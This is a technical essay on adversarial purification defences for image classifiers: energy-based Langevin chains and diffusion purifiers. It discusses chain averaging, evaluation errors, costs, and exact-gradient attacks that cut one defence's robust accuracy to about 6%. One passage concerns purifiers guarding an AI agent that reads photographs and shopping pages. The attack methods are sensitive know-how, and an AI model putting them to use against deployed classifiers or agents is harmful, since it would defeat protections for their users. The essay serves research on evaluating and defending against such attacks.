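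The limit doesn't guarantee that the perturbation is lost. For a fixed network, the process is deterministic, so a clean image and its altered version either produce the same choices and the same output, or their choices differ in at least one position. An attacker who knew the encoder could look for small changes that switch the choices in a useful way. Branch and colleagues argue that poison can't control the choices precisely, but they didn't test attacks designed to do so.

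Their images are also surprisingly accurate for such a small code. They report an average error equivalent to less than 1% of the pixel range, from at most 72 bytes per picture. The main network has 300 million parameters and purifies the same images it was trained on, so it may have memorised some of them. If so, it could be less accurate on new images, including test images.

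## Averaging over many chains, and what it costs

Unlike in PureGen, the defender at test time can average over many chains from the same image. This recovers a little under half of the natural accuracy that a single 1,500-update chain loses, but multiplies the computation by the number of chains.

### The ideal classifier and its estimate

Let T(x) be the random image that a chain of K updates produces from x, and let f be the classifier's logits, the raw class scores that a network normally converts into probabilities. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu define a new classifier as the expected output over all possible draws of noise:

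$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(T(x))\big]$$

F is an expectation over random chains, so it always gives the same image the same scores and label. Nobody can compute F exactly, because the expectation covers every possible sequence of noise draws. The average over H chains, F_H(x), estimates F(x) with a typical error proportional to 1/√H, so halving the error takes four times as many chains.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu treat F as the defence and the average over H chains as a measurement of it. An attack then succeeds only if it changes the label that F assigns. A wrong label from a few chains may be a measurement error.

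### Why one chain is a poor test

Suppose the defence labels a certain image of a frog correctly 95% of the time when it runs one chain. An attacker adjusts the image 50 times and checks the label with a fresh chain after each adjustment. Even if the adjustments have no effect, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, so an evaluator who stops at the first wrong label would very likely record a successful attack.

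According to *Stochastic Security*, earlier attackers and defenders usually judged random defences by one run, or by the 10 to 30 runs they had already used to compute the attack's gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that randomness also made a diffusion purifier hard to evaluate. The purifier's outputs varied so much that the classifier sometimes mislabelled images it would otherwise get right, so the attack's success rate was difficult to compare with results for other defences.

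Du and colleagues measured the variation by testing a diffusion purifier three times on the same 60 images. With one run per image, robust accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%, a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With 50 runs per image, the standard deviation fell to 1.7 points, equivalent to about one image in 60.

Du and colleagues also re-checked images from DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers. The original paper reported 46.9% robust accuracy for one defence, but they measured 61.6% when they judged each attacked image over 50 runs. Differences in the test images may explain part of the gap. The rest is consistent with the original evaluation having counted chance failures as successful attacks.

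Other researchers argue that testing a defence with a single run makes it look too strong. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until a run fails. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, call single-run evaluation statistically invalid because one run cannot show how often the defence would fail on that image. They note that a website may block someone after ten failed logins, but a spammer or phisher can often retry without limit.

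The two criticisms apply to different defences. If the defender classifies each image from one chain, an attacker can exploit chance failures by submitting the same image repeatedly. An image that fails 10% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten submissions. If the defender averages over 150 chains, a failure in one of them does not help the attacker, and an evaluator who counts it is testing a different defence from the one in use. Evaluators should therefore use as many chains as the defence does.

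### When averaging helps and when it hurts

The gain from averaging depends on the correct class's lead, which is its logit minus that of its strongest rival. Suppose the lead varies from chain to chain along a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ. The average lead over H chains then has the same mean but a standard deviation of σ/√H, and the defence makes a mistake whenever the average is negative:

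$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

with Φ as before. With an assumed standard deviation of 2 per chain, a mean lead of half a point in either direction gives these error rates:

| Replicates H | Mean lead +0.5 | Mean lead −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 21% | 79% |
| 50 | 4% | 96% |
| 150 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In the middle column, the chains usually preserve the class but noise often hides it. These errors are random, so averaging removes nearly all of them. In the right-hand column, the error is systematic because the chains usually favour the wrong class. Averaging therefore makes a wrong label almost certain, even though a single chain would give the right one 40% of the time.

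The required number of chains also varies widely between images. If the mean lead is 4, five chains bring the error rate below one in 100,000. If it is 0.05, the defence still errs 38% of the time with 150 chains. No fixed H is enough for every image, but images with such a small lead should be rare.

### How many replicates are enough

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu found many CIFAR-10 images whose predicted label changed between evaluations with about 10 chains but was consistently correct with about 150. They plotted the logits of two images that F classifies correctly. For one, the average logits of the correct class and its rival were well separated even with few chains. For the other, they overlapped so much that the defence would often misclassify the image even with a large H.

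The attacker needs fewer chains than the defender. In tests on 1,000 images, the BPDA+EOT attack stopped getting much stronger at 20 to 30 replicates per gradient, probably because it adds up many small adjustments, each with fresh noise, so errors in different gradients partly cancel. Errors in label checks don't cancel this way, because a single wrong result is enough to count the attack as a success.

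This difference led Hill, Mitchell and Zhu to check labels in two stages. At every attack step, they used the same 15 chains to compute the gradient and screen the label. If that label was wrong, they ran 150 chains and counted the attack as successful only if the label from their average was also wrong. They would have preferred to use 150 chains throughout, but the gradients would then have needed ten times as many chains.

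The image with a mean lead of 0.5 shows why the second stage matters. The average over 15 chains mislabels it 17% of the time, so a false alarm is practically certain over 50 attack steps, even if the attack never reduces the lead. A false success requires the average over 150 chains to mislabel it too. Both averages fail in about one step in 5,500, so the risk over 50 steps is about 0.9%.

For an image this close to the boundary, the second stage can take more computation than the attack. Eight false alarms at 150 chains each add 1,200 chains to the 750 that the attack uses. The method saves computation only because most images are farther from the boundary.

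Even 150 replicates leave some errors when an attack is very long. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu ran a 1,000-step attack with 20 chains per gradient. Most successes came within the first 50 steps, and they suspected that leftover randomness caused some of the later ones. The example supports this suspicion, because the same borderline image would produce a false success about 13% of the time over 1,000 steps.

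Hill and colleagues reused the two-stage check in 2022 for their stronger ImageNet attack. They confirmed each success with 64 chains, but said that using that many for every test was computationally infeasible. Du and colleagues separated the attack from the measurement completely. They saved the final attacked image, then measured its label with as many chains as they wanted, settling on 50 as a compromise between stability and computation. This avoids counting a chance failure of the defense partway through the attack, but it can miss a real success for the attack that a later step undoes.

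### How much accuracy averaging recovers

Du and colleagues measured natural accuracy on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images with one run and with 50 runs per image. Without purification, the classifier labelled 95.10% of them correctly. The smooth EBM in the table is their retrained version of the 2021 network. The last column gives the share of the accuracy lost to purification that averaging recovered.

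| Purifier | One run | 50 runs | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion, 100 steps | 88.82% | 93.33% | 72% |
| Discrete diffusion, 100 steps | 82.55% | 90.79% | 66% |
| Smooth EBM, 1,500 updates | 75.88% | 84.51% | 45% |
| Original EBM, 1,500 updates | 70.00% | 81.12% | 44% |

With one chain, the smooth EBM defence labelled 387 of the 510 images correctly, compared with 485 for the classifier alone. Averaging over fifty chains raised the number to 431, a gain of 44. The remaining net loss of 54 images is presumably mostly systematic.

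The EBMs had more random loss and more systematic loss than the diffusion purifiers. Averaging left fewer than two points of loss for the continuous diffusion model, so its errors came mostly from random variation between runs. Each EBM still had more than ten points of loss after averaging. To recover those points, a defender needs a better energy model or a classifier trained on purified images.

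Single-chain accuracy is also hard to measure precisely. In another experiment with the smooth EBM and the same images, Du and colleagues obtained 72.16% with one chain and 85.69% with 50. The two experiments differ by 3.7 points with one chain, but by only 1.2 with 50. Random variation between chains could account for both differences.

Accuracy figures from different papers also need to be compared with caution. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu reported 84.12% for the original EBM with 150 chains, three points higher than the 50-chain figure in the table. They used the whole test set of 10,000 images, while the table's figure comes from a sample of 510, which can easily be off by three points. The comparison therefore does not show that the extra 100 chains helped.

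### Averaging scores or counting votes

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu combine chains by averaging logits, but note that the same definition works with probabilities. Kassis and colleagues instead propose a majority vote for diffusion purifiers, in which each purified copy counts as one vote for its most likely class.

Voting discards the size of each lead. In the earlier example, with a mean lead of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, a vote among 50 chains gives the wrong label about 8% of the time, against 4% for averaged logits. With 150 chains, the error rates are 0.7% for voting and 0.1% for averaging. For small leads that follow a bell curve, voting needs about π/2 (1.57) times as many chains as averaging to be equally reliable.

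A vote does better when a few chains go badly wrong. Suppose 45 of 50 chains favour "frog" by one point, while the other five become oversaturated and favour "truck" by 12. The average lead for "frog" is −0.3, so the defence outputs "truck", although the vote is 45 to 5 for "frog". Averaging probabilities is a compromise that keeps some information about confidence but limits each chain's contribution to any class to one unit. It also gives "frog" here.

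Probabilities and vote shares also keep the theoretical limit that a small D_K places on an attack, which raw logits lack.

Voting also produces no useful gradient, because a small change to the image usually leaves every vote the same. This doesn't protect the classifier, because an attacker can compute gradients from the logits instead and use the vote only to check whether the attack has worked.

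Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, compared ways of reading the outputs of diffusion purifiers. The purifiers protected an AI agent that answers questions about text in photographs and chooses products on web pages. On unattacked photographs, one purifier lowered accuracy by an average of 10.8 points with a single run, but by only 4.0 points when 20 runs voted on the answer. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to runs disagreeing on some images, much as single chains disagree on CIFAR-10.

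For each purifier and task, they chose the rule for combining runs that gave the highest accuracy on unattacked images. For the purifier above, this was a vote over 20 runs on the photographs and averaged logits over four runs on the shopping pages. Another purifier did best with a vote on both tasks. Because no rule was best in every case, anyone reporting robustness should state the rule as well as the number of runs.

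### Why longer chains may need more replicates

The number of chains needed to reach a chosen error rate follows from the formula above:

$$H = \left(\frac{z\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

where z depends on the error rate and is about 2.33 for 1%. With a mean lead of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the defender needs 87 chains.

A longer chain can affect both m and σ. The correct class's mean lead should shrink as chains lose information about the starting image, and the leads may vary more as chains from the same image drift further apart. If doubling the chain length halved the mean lead, the defender would need about 350 chains instead of 87, each twice as long, and total computation would rise eightfold. The figure of 150 replicates comes from chains of 1,500 updates, so longer chains may need more.

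Running more chains compensates for mixing only up to a point, because fully mixed chains give every image the same average scores. If those scores favour "ship" by 0.3 and the evidence remaining from a frog image favours "frog" by only 0.1, the defender will label the image "ship" however many chains they run.

As a side effect, averaging also recovers information about the perturbation. The inequality that limits what one output image can reveal doesn't limit 150 output images in the same way, because they are repeated measurements of the same starting image and together can reveal something almost invisible in any one of them.

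Suppose an attack changes the mean lead on an image from 0.5 to −0.5. With one chain, accuracy on that image drops from 60% to 40%, and the total variation distance between the distributions of the lead before and after the attack is only 0.20. With 150 chains, accuracy drops from 99.9% to 0.1%, and the distance between the corresponding distributions of the average lead is 0.998. The attack's effect, which seems mostly lost in a single chain, is still present in the average.

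The effect on robust accuracy therefore depends on how many attacked images still have a positive mean lead. Du and colleagues report that averaging over 50 chains raised the smooth EBM's robust accuracy from 44.1% to 49.8% under BPDA+EOT. Under the exact-gradient attack, averaging lowered robust accuracy from 8.4% to 6.1%.

### What the defender pays

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu needed about 13 seconds to run 100 chains of 1,500 updates on one RTX 2070 Super, a consumer graphics card. At that rate, the 150 chains used to classify one 32-by-32 image take about 20 seconds. Each update requires one gradient of the energy, so each image takes 225,000 gradient evaluations. One card could process about 4,400 images a day, and a service receiving a million a day would need more than 220 cards.

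The base classifier is much larger than the EBM, and one attack step on it takes about as long as 30 Langevin updates. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu point out that 50 attack steps therefore take about as long as one chain of 1,500 updates, so a defender can clean images about as fast as an attacker targeting the base classifier can produce them. This assumes one chain per image, and with 150 chains the defender does about 150 times as much work as that attacker.

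The defence is practical only because the EBM is small. It has fewer than 700,000 parameters, and its updates run 20 to 30 times faster than those of the models by Du and Mordatch and by Grathwohl and colleagues. With one of those models, 150 chains of 1,500 updates would take 6.5 to 10 minutes per image. The computation needed for sampling was one reason why Hill, Mitchell and Zhu did not run BPDA+EOT on the two older defences.

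Because the chains are independent, a defender can shorten the wait by dividing them among many cards, though the total work stays the same. The 1,500 updates within a chain must run one after another, since each starts from the previous image, so adding cards cannot reduce the delay below the time one chain takes. For video, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu suggest processing frames in batches and accepting a fixed time lag.

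Using fewer chains for easy images could save more computation. A defender might start with ten chains and run the rest only if the average lead is small compared with its spread. The clearest images would then need less than a tenth of the full amount. The defender would have to set the stopping rule cautiously, because stopping early can cause additional errors by chance, and an attacker could search for images that trigger an early stop.

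Diffusion purifiers can also save time by taking fewer, larger steps. Lin and colleagues compared a 200-step version of one purifier with a four-step version that adds the same amount of noise. On a photograph with text, one run took 63.7 seconds with the long version and 1.4 seconds with the short one. Typical single runs of the two versions were about equally accurate. Twenty runs of the short version take 28 seconds, less than half as long as one run of the long version. An EBM defender can save much less time this way, because the Langevin update becomes inaccurate and then unstable as the step size grows.

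Cleaning training images takes far less computation than defending a classifier at test time. Purifying all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with one chain of 150 updates each takes 7.5 million updates, about as many as classifying 33 test images with 150 chains of 1,500 updates each. With a network as small and fast as the 2021 EBM, that would take about 11 minutes on one card. Branch and colleagues nevertheless describe iterative purifiers as impractical for large training pipelines and report that their single-pass method is more than 50 times faster. Running time would matter more for larger images and networks, or if the defender purified the data again in every round of training.

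### What an attack costs

A BPDA+EOT attack with 50 steps and 15 chains per step runs 750 chains, which takes about 98 seconds per image on the same card. For 10,000 images on four cards, this is 2.8 days, close to the 2.5 days that Hill, Mitchell and Zhu report for one evaluation of the test set. The true total differs slightly because they first classified every image with 150 chains, skipped those the defence already misclassified, and stopped each attack once it succeeded. The estimate suggests that 2.5 days covers only one of their five random restarts, so the full evaluation could have taken up to 12 days.

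The exact-gradient attack takes longer, partly because it saves memory by recomputing the intermediate images instead of storing them, which roughly doubles the time. Du and colleagues used 100 attack steps and 20 chains per step, or 2,000 chains per image. They report that a standard evaluation of the EBM defence takes 13 minutes per image, and re-checking a saved attacked image takes 27 seconds. At those rates, 510 images take 4.6 days to evaluate and less than four hours to re-check. The first figure is close to the 4.5 days they report for one EBM experiment, on workstations with RTX A2000 cards.

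Attacks on diffusion purifiers are similarly slow. For a continuous diffusion model, Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per image with exact gradients, 23 minutes with one approximate method and 4 minutes with another, which produced a weaker attack. In *Keep It Real*, one successful attack experiment on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 GPUs.

This computation slows research, but it doesn't make a defence robust. Robust accuracy depends on whether a perturbation within the allowed size can change the label. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu accept this principle in *Stochastic Security*, although they also mention that the long chain is a computational obstacle for attackers. If a harmful perturbation exists, a faster GPU or a better algorithm makes it quicker to find, even if the defence stays the same.

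The obstacle is also small for someone who wants to fool the defence on one particular image. The 98-second attack takes about as much computing time as five ordinary classifications with 150 chains. At an assumed rental price of 50 cents an hour for a card, it would cost less than 2 cents, and 13 minutes would cost about 11 cents. The attacker can submit the same image many times after computing it once, while the defender has to run 150 chains on every input, most of which nobody has attacked.

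Heavy computation is hardest on evaluators, who must attack hundreds or thousands of images to measure accuracy. They save computation by using fewer chains, fewer attack steps, smaller samples or approximate gradients, and most of these shortcuts weaken the attack. A computationally heavy defence can therefore receive a high robust accuracy because nobody has yet had enough computation to run the attack that would break it.

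## What exact-gradient attacks show about how much the chain forgets

In May 2026, Du and colleagues ran an exact-gradient attack on the 1,500-update EBM defence. Their result also measures how much the chain forgets, because the attacker changes only the chain's first image. If that change alters the labels at the end, the chain has not forgotten it.

### The attack and its results

The attack recomputes each update instead of storing it, so the exact gradient through all 1,500 updates fits in memory. Du and colleagues attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images in 100 steps, averaging each gradient over 20 chains. Their EBM had the same structure as the 2021 network, but they retrained it with smooth activations. The table gives accuracies over 50 new chains per image, run after the attack. The last two columns are for perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.5, less than a third of the 1.74 produced by changing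 every pixel value by 8/255.

| Purifier | Natural | BPDA+EOT, 8/255 | Exact, 8/255 | BPDA+EOT, length 0.5 | Exact, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth EBM, 1,500 updates | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% | 73.13% | 41.76% |
| Continuous diffusion | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% | 89.80% | 77.65% |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% | 85.10% | 68.23% |

At 8/255, the EBM defence correctly classified 31 of the 510 attacked images (6.08%). The 2021 paper had reported 54.90% accuracy for the original network under BPDA+EOT. When Du and colleagues used an adaptive step size in the attack, the EBM's accuracy was again 6.08%, and the diffusion purifiers' accuracies were 42.75% and 35.29%.

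The EBM also had the lowest natural accuracy of the three. Its chains lost more class information than the diffusion purifiers did and still gave less protection, so it wasn't just at a different point on the same trade-off.

Other groups had already found that Langevin purifiers do much worse when the attacker has better gradients. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked the score-based purifier of Yoon, Hwang and Lee with gradients computed directly through its updates. Robust accuracy fell from 66.9% under BPDA to 33.5%. With a larger classifier they measured 37.1%, close to the 37.7% that *ADBM* (2024), by a different group, reports for the same purifier with a classifier of that size. These chains were much shorter than 1,500 updates, so these results provide little evidence about long-run forgetting.

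*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports 38.5% accuracy under attack for a Langevin sampler built from a diffusion model, against 70.6% for ordinary diffusion purification. The sampler also pulled each image back towards the attacked input, which would have preserved some of the perturbation. The gradients were also approximate, because they were computed with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards in time but introduces numerical error. When Du and colleagues re-tested an adjoint attack on the continuous diffusion purifier, it left 91.7% accuracy on 100 images, so the 70.6% was probably far too high.

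### Why BPDA+EOT is a poor gauge of forgetting

An experiment by Lee and Kim shows what BPDA can miss. They tested a diffusion purifier with two kinds of guidance and with none. Guidance uses the input to steer denoising, which makes the purifier keep more of the input, including any perturbation in it. They compared BPDA with an attack that used gradients from a shortened version of the purifier, so these gradients were only nearly exact.

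| Guidance | Natural | BPDA | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared pixel difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

With more guidance, natural accuracy rose and robust accuracy under direct gradients collapsed, as we would expect if the purifier was preserving both the class information and the adversarial perturbation. Accuracy under BPDA barely changed. An evaluator with only the BPDA results would conclude that guidance preserves the class without reducing robustness.

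The same doubt applies to much of the evidence on Langevin chains. *Stochastic Security* measured its step-count curve with BPDA+EOT, an attack that takes purification into account. Crum and colleagues used the same attack when they found that longer training chains made a model more robust. Either improvement could shrink or disappear under exact gradients.

### From wrong labels to a minimum amount of memory

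Total variation distance, D_K, limits how much an attack can change the probability of any outcome, including the outcome "this chain gets the right label". For one image, let a(x) be the probability that a single chain from x ends with the correct label. Then

$$a(x) - a(x+\delta) \le D_K$$

Averaged over images, the left side is the fall in single-chain accuracy. Du and colleagues measured 75.88% before the exact-gradient attack and 8.43% after it, so the average distance was at least 0.67, give or take about 0.04 for sampling error. The distance is 1 before the first update because the clean and attacked images are different. After 1,500 updates it had fallen by at most about a third on average, and an ideal observer who saw one output could still tell which of the two images the chain started from at least 84% of the time.

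This is only a lower bound, because the classifier is insensitive to some differences between images and a better attack might lower accuracy further. It also applies only to the perturbations this attacker chose. The chain may forget others well, as it evidently did with those from the base-classifier attack, which lowered the 2021 defence's accuracy only from 84% to 79%. On the smooth model, BPDA+EOT perturbations lowered single-chain accuracy to 44.14%, which implies an average distance of at least 0.32.

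The inference is weaker for an individual image whose label changes. Suppose each chain casts one vote and the correct class leads its strongest rival by a share m. An attack can take away at most D_K of the correct class's share and add at most D_K to a rival's, so overturning the result requires

$$D_K \ge \frac{m}{2}$$

For the label to change, the distance must be at least 0.35 if the vote is 80% to 10%, but 0.01 is enough if the vote is 46% to 44%. In the closer vote, the label could change even if the chain has lost nearly all information about the perturbation.

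Could small leads explain most of the attack's success? They can't, because an attack that only tipped close votes would leave single chains right almost as often as before. With single-chain accuracy at 8.43%, no more than about 17% of the attacked images can have chains that are right at least half the time. On the rest, the wrong label is the usual result. (The rule about m is exact for votes. Du and colleagues averaged raw scores in their 50-chain results, which is why the single-chain figures are the better basis for this argument.)

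These proportions also explain why averaging helped under one attack and hurt under the other. Averaging reinforces whichever class most chains favour. Under BPDA+EOT, most chains still favoured the correct class for many images, though some missed it, and averaging raised robust accuracy from 44.14% (225 images) to 49.80% (254 images). Under exact gradients, most chains favoured a wrong class. A single chain got 43 images right, some of them by luck, and averaging cut the number to 31.

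Whether averaging raises or lowers accuracy depends on the attacked images rather than on the type of gradient. For exact-gradient perturbations of length 0.5, averaging left accuracy almost unchanged, from 41.96% to 41.76%. BPDA+EOT with an adaptive step size was a weaker attack, and averaging lowered accuracy slightly, from 56.67% to 55.10%. That difference is eight images and could be due to chance.

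### Unfinished mixing or the wrong region

A chain can retain the effect of a perturbation in two ways. The chain may not have finished mixing within the region of the correct class, so traces of the attacker's pattern remain in the final image. Or the perturbation may push the chain over an energy barrier early on, and the chain then mixes well within a region of the wrong class.

The remaining traces of an attack wouldn't need to be large to fool the classifier, which was trained only on ordinary images. In the earlier quadratic model, a perturbation along a direction with curvature 10 still has 47% of its size after 1,500 updates. An 8/255 attack would therefore leave a shift of almost 4/255 under the noise. Without that noise, a shift of this size is enough to fool an ordinary classifier.

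The energy gradient appears to have done little to remove short perturbations. These perturbations lowered single-chain accuracy from 75.88% to 41.96%, so the average distance was at least 0.34. With the 2021 step size of 0.01 and pixels from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 would give a distance of 0.48 if the energy were completely flat and the chain only added noise. Under the same assumptions, a distance of 0.34 after 1,500 updates in a quadratic valley corresponds to a curvature of about 9 along the attack direction, and a larger distance would mean a lower curvature.

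If unfinished mixing is the whole explanation and 9 is the right curvature, longer chains should help a great deal. The distances would be:

| Updates | Perturbation of length 0.5 | Perturbation of length 1.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| 3,000 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 6,000 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

If the chain were longer and the perturbation stayed the same, robust accuracy would rise towards natural accuracy, which would itself be falling. An attacker who recomputed the perturbation for the longer chain would look for directions in which it decays more slowly, so the real gain would be smaller than the table implies.

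If the perturbation sends chains into the wrong region, more updates help very little. The distance settles at the difference between the two sets of region probabilities and stays there until chains start crossing between regions, by which time they are also losing the class information. Robust accuracy would level off well below natural accuracy, then both would drift towards chance. The defender would need a different energy function, with ridges further from ordinary photographs.

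The published numbers fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two, because a ridge close to the image can reduce accuracy as much as a soft direction can.

Running the 510 saved attacked images through 6,000 updates would be an informative test, and would take only about 15 hours at the speed of Du and colleagues' re-checks. If accuracy recovered, the chain had needed more time to remove those perturbations. If it stayed near 6%, most of the chains were probably in the wrong region. Showing the purified images to people or to a separately trained classifier would also help. A chain in the wrong region should produce an image that really looks like another class, whereas leftover traces of the perturbation would mostly mislead the classifier the attacker targeted.

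Fully measuring how much the chain forgets requires a new exact-gradient attack at every chain length, which is slow. Du and colleagues took 4.5 days for one experiment at 1,500 updates, so one at 6,000 would take about 18 days. Nobody appears to have published such a sweep for long Langevin chains. Grathwohl and colleagues gave their attacker gradients through the sampler, but they stopped at ten updates.

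The nearest substitute comes from diffusion purifiers, where the amount of added noise corresponds to chain length. Lee and Kim varied the number of noising steps from 30 to 300 and used only five denoising steps, few enough to compute gradients directly. Natural accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose up to 200 steps and then fell. Between 100 and 200 steps, robust accuracy rose from 44.8% to 50.4% with a sampler that adds noise while denoising, and from 37.2% to 51.3% with one that doesn't. Nie and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in robust accuracy under their weaker attack.

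For these purifiers, more forgetting helps against an attacker with good gradients, but the benefit stopped at about 50%. This modestly supports the unfinished-mixing explanation. A diffusion model denoises with gradients learned at many noise levels, while a Langevin chain uses a single energy throughout, so extra updates may not affect the chain the way extra noise affected these purifiers.

### Whether chaos hides the gradient

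*Stochastic Security* argues that chaos is a second reason the defence works, because attackers can't obtain informative gradients through a chaotic transformation. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu made this argument about BPDA, but if it were true in general, attacks that use exact gradients would also fail.

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives good theoretical reasons for the worry. The gradient through a repeated process contains a product of matrices, one for each step. If those matrices typically stretch some direction, the product can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the gradient may be useless even though it is mathematically correct.

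In one example from Metz and colleagues, a neural network controls a simulated walking robot with some randomness in its actions. Averaged over that randomness, the robot's score changes smoothly as the network's settings change, so there is a sensible direction for improvement. But the variance of the exact gradients grows exponentially with the length of the simulation, and a reliable average soon requires an impractical number of them. Metz and colleagues point out that estimating the slope from the scores alone, without derivatives, can then work better.

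If this had happened in the smooth EBM, the attack should have failed. A few chains with enormous gradients would have dominated each 20-chain average. The attack uses only the sign of that average for each colour value, so the changes would have been close to random, and random changes of 8/255 do little harm. Accuracy fell to 6%, so the gradients must have pointed in a useful direction often enough over 100 steps.

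The chaos argument therefore fails for this model as a general defence against gradient attacks. The 2021 measurement of chaos could still be correct. The Lyapunov exponent may be positive but too small to matter over 1,500 updates, or the retrained smooth network, for which Du and colleagues give no exponent, may not be chaotic at all. A network further into the chaotic range might still defeat attacks that use exact gradients, but an attacker could then use methods that don't need them.

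A simpler explanation for BPDA's weakness is that it ignores how the chain responds to a change in the input. Exploding derivatives can't harm BPDA directly, because it never differentiates the chain.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu had another reason to expect little from exact gradients. On the earlier energy models, their simple base-classifier attack did at least as much damage as the published attacks that differentiated through the sampler. They suspected that the second derivatives in those attacks might hide the useful signal. The smooth model is a counterexample, so this isn't true of Langevin defences in general, though it may be true of particular networks.

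### Does the result apply to the 2021 network?

No exact-gradient attack has broken the original network. Its activations have zero second derivative, so exact gradients give an attacker no more information than BPDA does. Du and colleagues measured the network's robust accuracy at 53.50% with 50 chains, close to the 2021 figure.

It would be surprising if the original network forgot so much more than the smooth version. The original activation multiplies negative inputs by 0.05 and leaves positive ones unchanged, while the smooth one changes its slope gradually from about 0.02 to 1, mostly within 0.03 of zero. The two defences also perform similarly on everything else. Their natural accuracies are less than four points apart, and under the same BPDA+EOT attack with adaptive steps, the original's accuracy is 53.50% and the smooth version's is 55.10%. Most likely, the original also retains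 the perturbation, but its derivatives leave out the jumps between linear pieces that an attacker would need to exploit. This remains an inference because retraining also changed the weights.

An attacker could check it by computing perturbations on the smooth model and trying them on the original, or by smoothing the activations only when computing the gradient. Du and colleagues leave networks with non-smooth activations to future work.

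The sample of 510 images is small, but chance can't explain the gap between 6.08% and 49.80%, because the first figure is uncertain by about two points either way and the second by about four. A bigger limitation is that the EBM result comes from one group and one retrained model. However, Hill worked on both the 2021 defence and the 2026 attack, so a misunderstanding of the defence is unlikely.

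Du and colleagues' gradients matched ordinary ones to about one part in a million where memory allowed a comparison. Their 41.76% for the continuous diffusion purifier is also close to the 42.2% that *ADBM* reports for the same type of purifier with a larger classifier and fewer denoising steps. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several groups now recompute steps to get complete gradients through diffusion purifiers. Repeating the test on a second long-chain EBM, trained by someone else, would show whether the collapse to 6% is typical.
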